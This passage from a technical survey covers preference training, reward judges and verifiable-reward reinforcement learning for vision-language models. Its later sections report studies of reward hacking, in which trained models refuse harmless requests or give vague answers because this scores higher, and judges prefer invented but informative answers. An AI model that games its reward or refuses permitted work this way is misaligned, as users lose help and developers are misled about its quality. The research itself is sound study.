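In some pairs, the rejected answer is wrong in an obvious way, while in others the two differ by a small detail. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found that DPO mostly increases its margin on the obvious pairs. Their method estimates difficulty with two existing models. CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, scores both answers, and LLaVA-1.5 computes how probable each one is. A large gap between the two answers means an easy pair. They convert the gaps to values $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{m}$ between 0 and 1 and combine them:

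$$\hat{\beta} = 1 + \frac{a_C\,\hat{c} + a_M\,\hat{m}}{a_C + a_M}$$

Here $a_C$ and $a_M$ are the shares of pairs that CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 rank correctly. The method multiplies the DPO margin by $\hat{\beta}$, which is close to 1 for the hardest pairs and close to 2 for the easiest. With the paper's β of 0.2, a hard pair reaches a loss of 0.37 when its log-ratios differ by 4, and an easy pair reaches it when they differ by 2. The easy pair produces larger updates at first, but they shrink sooner, so it moves the model less far from the reference. MM-RLHF also raised β for clear pairs, but to give them more influence. The reasons given for these similar changes are opposite, and we can decide between them only by experiment.

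Qiu and colleagues used 180,000 pairs with automatically generated errors. Ordinary DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 35.7%, while DA-DPO reduced it to 28.0%. The difference was larger on GQA, a test of reasoning about photos, where accuracy fell from 62.0% to 45.3% with ordinary DPO but only to 59.8% with DA-DPO. Dropping the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs instead of using DA-DPO gave accuracies of 53–56%.

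Another team had released the ordinary DPO model used in this comparison, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO lowered GQA accuracy only from 63.0% to 60.9%, and DA-DPO lowered it to 61.5%. Qiu and colleagues also trained separate models on pairs from four levels of difficulty and found that the hardest pairs were not always the most useful. They suspect that the hardest group contained mislabelled pairs, in which the rejected answer was correct.

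### Does online training do better?

DPO is usually offline, with pairs collected before training, while online methods score new answers as the model writes them. Amirloo and colleagues compared both kinds on LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters, using POVID's images and prompts for every method. In online DPO, a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model ranked the new answers. Mixed DPO took half its pairs from POVID and half from the model being trained. PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, used a reward model trained on VLFeedback.

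| Training | Hallucination test (higher is better) | Open questions (LLaVA-Bench) | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| Offline DPO | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5% |
| Online DPO | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5% |
| Mixed DPO | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5% |
| PPO | 3.09 | 80.2 | 67.2% |
| RLOO | 2.72 | 78.7 | 64.6% |

Offline DPO matched PPO on hallucination with less compute, and online DPO was better at open-ended questions. Mixing the two DPO methods worked best here, but on RLHF-V's data the mixture added little, and online DPO was at least as good as offline DPO on nearly every test. Reinforcement learning depended on the reward model, and the model's answers collapsed when the reward model was trained on POVID's pairs. A better reward model might therefore change the ranking. The models tested are also all from 2024.

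Two text-only studies help explain the pattern. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found that repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round largely because they use a separate preference model, not only because the answers are fresh. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school mathematics. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods at 46 times the cost. It did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. At that size it solved 58.0% of problems, compared with 54.4% for supervised tuning and 49.8% for DPO.

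The same study tested 20 variants of DPO, and the only one that differed significantly from the original was worse. This is a reason to doubt small gains from new loss functions, although none of those variants could add a comparison between images. Zou and colleagues tested several methods on a 2-billion-parameter multimodal model. Ordinary DPO, PPO and GRPO each averaged above 58.7, while a multimodal variant called MM-DPO averaged less than 58.7.

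The survey *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes DPO as more stable and needing less compute, and reinforcement learning as more flexible because it can combine several kinds of reward. It lists Qwen2.5-VL among the models trained with DPO. That model's successor, Qwen3-VL, relies on distillation and reinforcement learning instead.

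### Do the gains reach other tasks?

Reducing hallucinations doesn't reliably improve performance elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues reported that POVID improved LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning. But when Amirloo and colleagues trained the stronger LLaVA 1.6 separately on three public datasets, each lowered its MM-Vet score of 43.9. RLHF-V lowered it the most, to 37.2, while VLFeedback barely lowered it. The researchers suspect that the datasets lack the specialised knowledge needed to improve a better model. HA-DPO also lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the cognition part of MME, another general benchmark, from 356 to 314.

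The damage depends on the data as well as the method. When 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback replaced the automatically generated errors, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's GQA score by only about two points, and DA-DPO's advantage shrank to half a point.

Preference training can also shift a model's general bias towards one source without improving how it weighs evidence. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes DPO on 1,834 pairs in which an image of a text passage supported a false answer. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came last, the image or the text. Training reduced its reliance on the image when the image came last, but made it favour the text even more when the text came last.

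### Fewer errors or fewer details?

As with CHAIR, a model can lower its hallucination rate on AMBER by describing less. AMBER therefore also measures coverage, the share of labelled objects that a description mentions. The POVID and HA-DPO figures below come from retests by Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Model | Answers with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Bunny 3B | 64.9% → 37.7% | 75.6% → 67.4% |
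| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% → 24.5% | 51.8% → 52.4% |
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% → 34.3% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% → 35.6% | 51.6% → 52.1% |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% → 11.6% | 51.6% → 47.9% |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.4% → 28.0% | 51.0% → 57.4% |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70.4% → 51.8% | 74.8% → 64.1% |

Omitting objects explains part of some gains but not all of them. On LLaVA-1.5, mDPO and DA-DPO reduced hallucination while coverage held steady or rose. Coverage fell in both models that initially covered about three quarters of the objects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OPA-DPO makes a model "slightly conservative". On POPE's hardest questions, the model answered yes less often, and the share of its yes answers that were correct (precision) rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

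Published figures for the same method can also differ for this reason. Three papers report AMBER hallucination rates of 19.7%, 30.9% and 35.6% for LLaVA-1.5 with HA-DPO, with coverage of 33.6%, 49.8% and 52.1% respectively. The descriptions with the lowest hallucination rate also mention the fewest objects.

The scoring in some benchmarks also favours sparse answers. In MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 judges from a reference answer and a short list of objects, without seeing the picture, so it can mark a correct extra detail as a hallucination. If the list for the kitchen photo omits the salt shaker, a caption that mentions it loses points. Amirloo and colleagues gave the image to the judge, GPT-4o, and found that its scores agreed better with human assessments.

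## Can a reward model tell whether an answer fits the image?

The RLAIF-V experiments showed that a model trained on AI feedback can inherit the mistakes of its judge, the model that scores answers or picks the better of two. It therefore matters whether the judge uses the image at all.

### Scores, critiques and steps

The simplest judge is a standard reward model, which gives each answer a single score. IXC-2.5-Reward, the 7-billion-parameter model in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), works this way. It is fast because it writes no text, but it gives no reason for its score. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that Bradley–Terry training uses only differences between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to other answers to the same request. A caption with a score of 0.8 isn't necessarily better than an answer about a chart with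 a score of 0.6.

Other judges, such as MM-RLHF's reward model, write a critique before giving a verdict. Developers can prompt any capable multimodal model to do this without training a judge. Critiques take more computation, but a developer can read them and notice, for example, that the judge mistook the salt shaker in the kitchen photo for a glass.

A step-level judge, or process reward model, scores each step of a solution. VisualPRM (2025) does this for problems with images. In the earlier bar chart, sales rose from 40 boxes to 50, an increase of 25%. If a solution misreads the second bar as 48 and then correctly divides 8 by 40, an ideal step-level judge would reject the reading and accept the division.

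Human labels for every step are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a model complete the solution many times from each step, then label the step by how often those attempts reach the right answer. After the misreading, few attempts will reach the correct 25%, so both the misreading and the valid division that follows it get low labels. But if a solution misreads the bars as 44 and 55, the attempts still reach 25%, and the misreading gets a high label.

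Tests of step-level judges therefore need labels from elsewhere. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes two such tests. SVIP turns solutions into executable programs and uses the programs to label each step automatically. VLRMBench uses AI annotations checked by people, and covers whole answers and critiques as well as steps.

### What counts as a correct judgement

Most benchmarks for judges consist of preference pairs with an image. The judge is correct if it picks the preferred answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

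*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 such pairs. About 60% of them test hallucination, and the rest cover reasoning and general requests. For the hallucination and general items, the researchers had four small models judge a large pool of existing pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. People then removed ambiguous and mislabelled pairs.

Because of this filter, a judge can score far below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, got 28.3%. The filter also makes good judges score lower than they would on ordinary answers. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks.

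In 2024 the best judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 67.2%, and GPT-4o, with 65.8%. Several judges trained for the task have since scored higher. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.3% for Omni-RewardModel-BT, which outputs a score. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 75.2% for Proxy-GRM, which writes its own evaluation criteria, and 71.9% for R1-Reward, an earlier judge that writes critiques. *MSRL* (2026) gives R1-Reward's scores by category. In the newest entry, Li, Fan and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL and trained a small single-layer probe to turn its internal representation into a score.

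| Judge | Output | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Critique | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Critique | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward (January 2025) | Score | 84.7% | 62.5% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| R1-Reward (2025) | Critique | 63.8% | 85.7% | 64.8% | 71.9% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT (October 2025) | Score | 81.5% | 94.2% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
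| Proxy-GRM (March 2026) | Critique | Not compared here | 93.1% | Not compared here | 75.2% |
| Probe on Qwen3-VL 32B (October 2026) | Score | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 72.4% |

The newer judges have improved mostly on hallucination items. In reasoning, none of those with a listed score matches GPT-4o from 2024. Part of the hallucination gain may come from familiar data, because Omni-RewardModel-BT was trained on 83,124 pairs from RLAIF-V, one of the datasets from which VL-RewardBench takes its hallucination items. The general-purpose models in the table are two years old, so the table can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 judge.

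Multimodal RewardBench (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers more kinds of task, with 5,211 items on general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. In one item, a photo shows a traffic light with a sign, and the question is how many directions a car could take when the light turns green. The correct answer lists three and the rejected one gives two. In the preference items, both answers are correct or both are incorrect, and the label records which one people preferred. In one set of safety items, the question is whether a person in a picture is rich or poor, and the correct answer is "unclear".

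For knowledge and mathematics, the pairs came from a single model, and each contained one answer with the right final result and one with a wrong result. Experts then checked the reasoning in the answers with right results and discarded about 40% of them because the reasoning was flawed. A judge that checked only the final result would have accepted the discarded answers.

The best models in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 72%. The public release leaves out 500 items, and on the remaining 4,711 the largest probe by Li, Fan and colleagues scored 73.3%, about the same as GPT-4o's 72.8%. But the overall score can mislead. On the bias items, their 2-billion-parameter probe scored 99.8% and their 8-billion-parameter probe 18.7%. The researchers traced this gap to answer length, which pushed the two probes' ratings in opposite directions, so they learned little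 about bias from these items.

### Nine tasks, written criteria and ties

Omni-RewardBench, which Jin and colleagues released in October 2025, extends these tests to five modalities: text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. It has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. Four tasks involve text answers to requests that are either text alone or text with an image, video or audio clip. The other five involve generating images, video, audio or 3D objects, or editing an image.

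An annotator also wrote a criterion for each item in ordinary language. For the medicine box, one criterion might favour the answer that states the dose most briefly, and another the answer that explains the warnings. The better answer can change with the criterion, so a judge that applies the same standard to every item will get some wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this by removing the training pairs that came with written criteria, and their scoring model's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 58.7%.

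Annotators could also mark a pair as a tie. With ties included, a judge has three options and random guessing gives 33%. The results for the four tasks with text answers, ties included, are:

| Judge | Text only | With image | With video | With audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.1% | 54.9% | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7% | 61.6% | 67.0% | Not tested |
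| Gemma 3 27B | 77.2% | 61.2% | 67.0% | Not tested |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 75.3% | 60.2% | 68.9% | 70.6% |

All five judges did best on text. Ties partly explain the low scores for images. Without ties, GPT-4o scored 75.6% on images and 77.1% on video, so most of the gap between the two disappears. Judging generated audio was much harder for general-purpose models. GPT-4o's audio version scored 44.5% with ties included.

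Jin and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best commercial judge, with 66.5% overall, but that average excludes the two audio tasks, on which Claude was not tested. GPT-4o averages 67.8% on the same seven tasks. Judges that score answers also have an advantage when ties count, because they declare a tie when two scores are close enough, and the researchers report accuracy at whichever threshold for closeness works best.

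Omni-RewardModel-BT has the highest audio score even though its preference data contains no audio. Training the same base model on text pairs alone raised its accuracy on audio questions from 60.5% to 69.8%. Judging skills may carry over from text to audio, or a judge may often be able to pick the better answer without listening to the clip.

### Judging from the text alone

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how much a reward model needs the image. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B and trained each on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V. The models averaged 91.4% on new pairs from their own training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

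The researchers then repeated the training and testing without any images. Accuracy on pairs from the same dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average. Judges trained with images lost 2.8 points when tested without them. The datasets therefore contain textual clues to the right choice, and the judges learned these clues even when they had the images. In POVID, for example, the inserted errors often add descriptive details that have nothing to do with the question. Length explains only a little of the text-only judges' accuracy, since they stayed accurate on pairs balanced for length.

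These clues fail on other data. Li, Wen and colleagues divided each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only judge got right and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary judge, which had the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group.

Their remedy is to train two copies of the judge side by side, one with images and one without. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the copy with images on a given pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss of the text-only copy, the first copy's loss on that pair gets the weight:

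$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

Suppose the copy with images gives the correct choice a probability of 80% on each of two pairs, for a loss of 0.22. On the first pair, the text-only copy gives the correct choice 95%, so its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.19. On the second pair, the text-only copy gives it only 30%, so its loss is 1.20 and the weight is 0.84. The second pair counts more than four times as much because the text alone points to the wrong answer. Developers discard the text-only copy after training, so using the judge takes no extra computation.

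Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, on familiar ones. The researchers also used the judges for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the judge picks one. With 64 answers per question, the ordinary judge trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the reweighted judge raised it to 44.5.

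Judges that write critiques have a similar weakness. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the images from VL-RewardBench, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 57.9%. None of the six judges they tested lost more than about four percentage points.

They traced much of the problem to a preference for informative answers. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer gives a name and claims it appears on a bench, while the other correctly says that no name is visible. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly whether the photo showed one. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o was 58.6 points less accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong one. Making the answers equally long reduced this gap only to 45.5 points.

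The BIRCH method has the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version. It raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

Li, Wei and colleagues concluded from VL-RewardBench that perception is the main limit on judges, because the judges made more mistakes about which objects were present than about reasoning. The park example suggests that some of these judges could see the evidence but didn't use it. The benchmark also exaggerates the contrast, because it selected for pairs that small models get wrong among the hallucination items but not among the reasoning items.

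### Does reinforcement learning make better judges?

Training a model to judge answers helps. Li, Wei and colleagues found that supervised training on example judgements raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision 7B by 14.7 points when it scored answers separately and by 9.2 points when it compared them.

R1-Reward adds reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the human label. Generative RLHF-V, also from 2025, trains a judge the same way, then has it compare the answers in a group and uses those comparisons to reward the main model.

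R1-Reward scores 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, well above GPT-4o, but *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists Skywork-VL-Reward, a scoring judge of the same size, at 73.0%. In the same comparison, MM-RLHF's reward model scores 50.2%, no better than guessing.

Jin and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of the gain because they tested a judge alongside its starting model. They trained the judge from Qwen2.5-VL 7B with GRPO on 10,000 pairs. Its accuracy on Omni-RewardBench rose from 55.8% to 60.2% with ties and from 67.4% to 69.7% without them. Accuracy improved on images but fell on video, from 68.4% to 63.9% with ties. Their scoring model did better overall, but it was trained on about 30 times as much data and started from a different model.

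A judge that guesses between two verdicts earns the reward half the time, however bad its critique. *MJ1* (2026) tries to base the verdict on the evidence. Its judge first notes what each image shows, then extracts the claims in each answer and checks them against those notes. Prompting a model to follow this order, with no extra training, raised accuracy on a multimodal reasoning test by 1.7 points. Training also rewards the judge for consistent verdicts when the input images are swapped.

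*MSRL* needs fewer multimodal comparisons because it does most of its reinforcement learning on text comparisons and uses multimodal ones only in a smaller final stage. Since judges already tend to make too little use of images, judges trained this way should also be tested with the images removed.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Li, Wei and colleagues found that judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores were also better at best-of-N selection. The researchers had six judges choose among eight answers to each MMMU-Pro question. The correlation between the judges' VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement from their selections was above 0.9 for both models that wrote the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision 7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. But VL-RewardBench takes some of its reasoning items from MMMU-Pro, so the two tests are not independent.

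In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship for their probes, which they had trained on web captions paired with altered copies (changing a red fence to blue, for example). Two probes trained on different parts of this data scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3% excluding the safety items. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination items, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, but the probe that did worse there did better on reasoning. Probes with similar overall scores can therefore reward quite different things.

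The researchers also trained a probe on a model's own answers, which programs had checked for errors. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the probe it replaced. But when it chose among 16 captions, the CHAIR hallucination rate was 5.1 points lower than for the model's ordinary captions. The probes trained on altered captions did not produce this improvement. A developer choosing a judge should therefore test it on answers from the model it will be used with. Testing it on pairs of answers alone may not be enough. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a test in which people ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts, which is closer to what best-of-N selection requires.

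Training a model against a judge demands more of the judge than using it to select answers, because strong optimisation pushes the model towards unfamiliar answers that the judge scores less reliably (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). A benchmark of fixed pairs contains few such answers. Li, Fan and colleagues also cite a text-only study by Wen and colleagues (2025), which found that models trained against similarly accurate judges can perform quite differently.

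Their training experiment was small, with one round of DPO on pairs of the model's own captions. The CHAIR rate fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a probe chose the pairs and to 41.4% with pairs that programs had checked. It fell to 41.2% with random pairs, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a judge.

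## What happens when models are rewarded for checkable answers?

A learned judge can score an informative false answer above a less informative true one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this by using a program to check the final answer. But the program doesn't check how the model reached that answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on a careful reading of the image.

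### Rewards for the answer and its format

In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of the method. They applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, without a supervised warm-up. A response earned 1 point for a correct final answer and another 0.5 if the reasoning and the answer each appeared between the required markers.

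The 15,616 training problems come from Chinese school textbooks and exams. Meng and colleagues kept only fill-in-the-blank problems so that fewer wrong solutions would earn a reward. Lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions. If a model picks at random among four options and GRPO samples eight answers, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right.

During training, the researchers also dropped every problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Without this filter, accuracy improved at first and then fell almost to zero. The finished 7B model scored 73.0% on MathVista, a collection of mathematics questions with pictures. Training on mathematics alone also improved its performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model had hardly gained new knowledge but had become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.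 If that is right, RLVR can teach a model to read a chart reliably only if the model already reads it correctly some of the time.

### Does a supervised warm-up help?

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, tried reinforcement learning with and without a warm-up on worked solutions. They wanted solutions in the style of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that often questions and corrects its own steps but accepts only text. A multimodal model therefore described each picture in detail, and DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from the description. Huang and colleagues kept the 200,000 examples whose solutions reached the right answer. This filter has the same weakness as the reward, since a solution can reach the right answer through a mistaken description.

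Reinforcement learning then used 10,000 mathematics problems. After the warm-up, a response earned 1 point if both its answer and its format were correct, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the 7B model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.7% |
| Warm-up only | 44.5% |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning with up to 16,000 tokens per answer | 47.7% |
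| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning with up to 4,000 tokens, later 8,000 | 55.4% |

The warm-up alone made the model worse. Its answers averaged 3,566 tokens, compared with 1,285 after reinforcement learning alone, and the correct ones tended to be shorter. An initial limit on answer length pushed the model towards solutions that worked. Most of the benefit came from this early limit, because a model kept to 4,000 tokens throughout still scored 54.3%. Without the warm-up, the limit did little, and the model scored 51.8%.

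The full recipe raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49.9% to 55.6% for the 7B model, from 53.9% to 64.9% for a 32B model and from 57.9% to 66.8% for a 72B model. The two larger models trained on additional data, so the figures don't show that larger models benefit more from the same training.

Gains from different papers are hard to compare because the starting scores differ. Huang and colleagues list the 7B model at 68.1% on MathVista before their additional training. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, measured the same model at 55.9%, and it reached only 65.5% after their GRPO training. Different prompts and scoring software can cause such gaps. A model can also gain points by learning to present its answers in the expected form, without reasoning any better.

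### Equal credit for reading and guessing

In the pharmacy's bar chart, sales rose from 40 boxes in April to 50 in May, an increase of 25%. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to the question about the increase:

| Answer | How the model reached it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Read both bars correctly and divided 10 by 40 | 1 | +1 |
| 25% | Guessed a common round figure | 1 | +1 |
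| 20% | Misread May as 48 and divided 8 by 40 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | Read both bars correctly and divided 10 by 50 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The guess therefore gets as much credit as the careful reading. A format reward doesn't change this if all four answers follow the format, because it adds the same amount to each and cancels out.

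Across many charts, reading the chart will give the correct answer more often than guessing, so training still favours reading, but only slightly if guesses are usually right.

### Training on gray rectangles

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much of a typical gain depends on the training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and repeated the training with a gray rectangle in place of every diagram. They tested both versions with the real diagrams. Accuracy was 17.5% before training. It rose by 23.8 percentage points after training with the real diagrams and by 12.5 points after training with the gray rectangles. About half of the gain therefore required no visual information during training. For the 7B model, the share was 78%.

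Learning to format answers explains little of this. On questions where the 3B model gave a readable answer before training, gray training still produced 51% of the normal gain.

These models still used images to some extent. Without the diagrams at test time, no version improved by more than 5 points over the starting model. But when Gao and colleagues trained on another dataset, removing the images barely lowered their GRPO model's accuracy, and a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 3.5 points higher on MathVista without images. How much a trained model depends on the image thus varies with the training data and the test, so one benchmark isn't enough to measure it.

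A benchmark score can also rise while a visual skill declines. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps with real diagrams, this time also updating the encoder. In two runs, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. They also showed the model pairs of plots and asked for the coordinates of the same named point in each, where the correct answers differed. The share of pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%.

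Their remedy changes the questions but keeps the same reward. A typical question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot without naming the point, so the model has to find it before reading its position. The model can almost never guess the answer from the text alone. After 100 training steps on such questions, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with more points than any in the training set. The encoder and the connector were frozen, so the language model must have learned to make better use of the same image vectors.

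Gray training produced almost none of this gain. Adding a caption from which the model could work out the answer also made training less effective. After 30 steps, accuracy had risen by 12.0 points with captions and by 32.3 points without them, even though the model earned nearly full reward in both cases.

Training only on plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided this drop, with accuracy at 51.9%, and kept more than 80% of the improvement in finding points. The evidence comes from computer-drawn plots, and it is much harder to guarantee that a question about a natural photo can't be answered without the image.

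### When refusing pays

Some rewards don't check the content of the answer at all. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens then. They trained Qwen3-VL at four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on requests with images where the model has to decide whether to answer or refuse. Each request had a label of harmless, risky or ambiguous. They compared three rewards:

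- The outcome-only reward gives points for answering or refusing, depending on the label.
- The answer-aware reward adds points for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and deducts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

"Outcome-only" usually refers to a reward for the correct final answer, as in the chart example. Here it covers only the choice between answering and refusing. For a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If the model considers a request risky with probability $p$, its expected reward for refusing is:

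$$3p - 1.5(1-p) = 4.5p - 1.5$$

The expected reward for answering is the same amount with the opposite sign, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one third. For example, if a model assigns a 40% probability that a question about the daily limit on a medicine box is an attempt to plan an overdose, refusing has the higher expected reward, even though the question is probably harmless by the model's own estimate. In the clearly labelled training set, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky, so refusing everything would get more reward than answering everything. For ambiguous requests, refusing always gets more reward than answering (2 points versus 0.5).

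All three rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word, so under the outcome-only reward, a vague 10-word reply to a harmless question earns 0.9 points more than a full 100-word answer.

To measure the damage, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge. It received the image, the request, its label and a reference answer, and marked a response as reward hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly or ignored the question. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained model's responses with this mark. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among only those responses that the training reward scores higher than the supervised model's response to the same request:

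$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}) \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

$y_{\text{RL}}$ is the response after reinforcement learning, and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model's response. Suppose the judge marks 40 of 100 responses as hacking, and the reward rose for 50 of the 100, including 25 of the marked ones. The RHR is then 40% (40/100) and the NRFR is 50% (25/50), so hacking is more common where the reward improved.

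The table gives the hacking rate on 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky requests.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the outcome-only reward less, but the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses as worse than its responses before reinforcement learning. At most a third of these worse responses met the judge's definition of hacking, so a developer who tracked only the hacking rate would miss most of the decline. With the answer-aware reward, average quality improved at every size, though 26.4% of the 32B model's responses still got worse.

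Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate. For the 2B model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward.

Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR exceeded the RHR for the 2B and 32B models under both of these rewards, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure cannot quite prove this, because it doesn't account for whether the supervised model's response was also hacking, so it also counts old failures that now score slightly higher. The high share of responses that got worse is better evidence of new damage.

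The judge is a Qwen model and may favour answers that resemble those of its own family. Another Qwen model wrote the reference answers. Yao and colleagues relied on the judge rather than large-scale human ratings, and they acknowledge that it may have biases. Because every trained model also belongs to the Qwen3-VL family, such a bias would distort the absolute rates more than the comparisons between rewards.

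### Can a reward check the evidence as well?

The evidence-aware reward was meant to improve grounding, but it led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at all four sizes. The difference of 2.2 to 3.4 points is only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, though its consistency makes chance less likely. A model can earn the evidence points by listing objects in the photo without using them to answer, as in "I can't help with that. The image shows a box, a spoon and a table."

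For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the image supported each response. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence rewards help only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the two checks ran on different tasks, which could explain part of the difference in results. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the judge in the test, and a policy trained to satisfy a verifier will tend to look better when the same model grades it.

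Rewarding only the format did little to improve accuracy on the chart questions. The reward grew to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy grew to just 1.1 times.

A separate stress test compared three reinforcement learning algorithms. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. GRPO had a hacking rate of 48–53% across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, and RLOO had a rate of 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. At 2B, GRPO was also the slowest to increase its reward, so its resistance to hacking may only reflect slower learning, which would be a drawback with a good reward. Developers would not use such a reward in practice, and the ranking may not hold for rewards with milder flaws.

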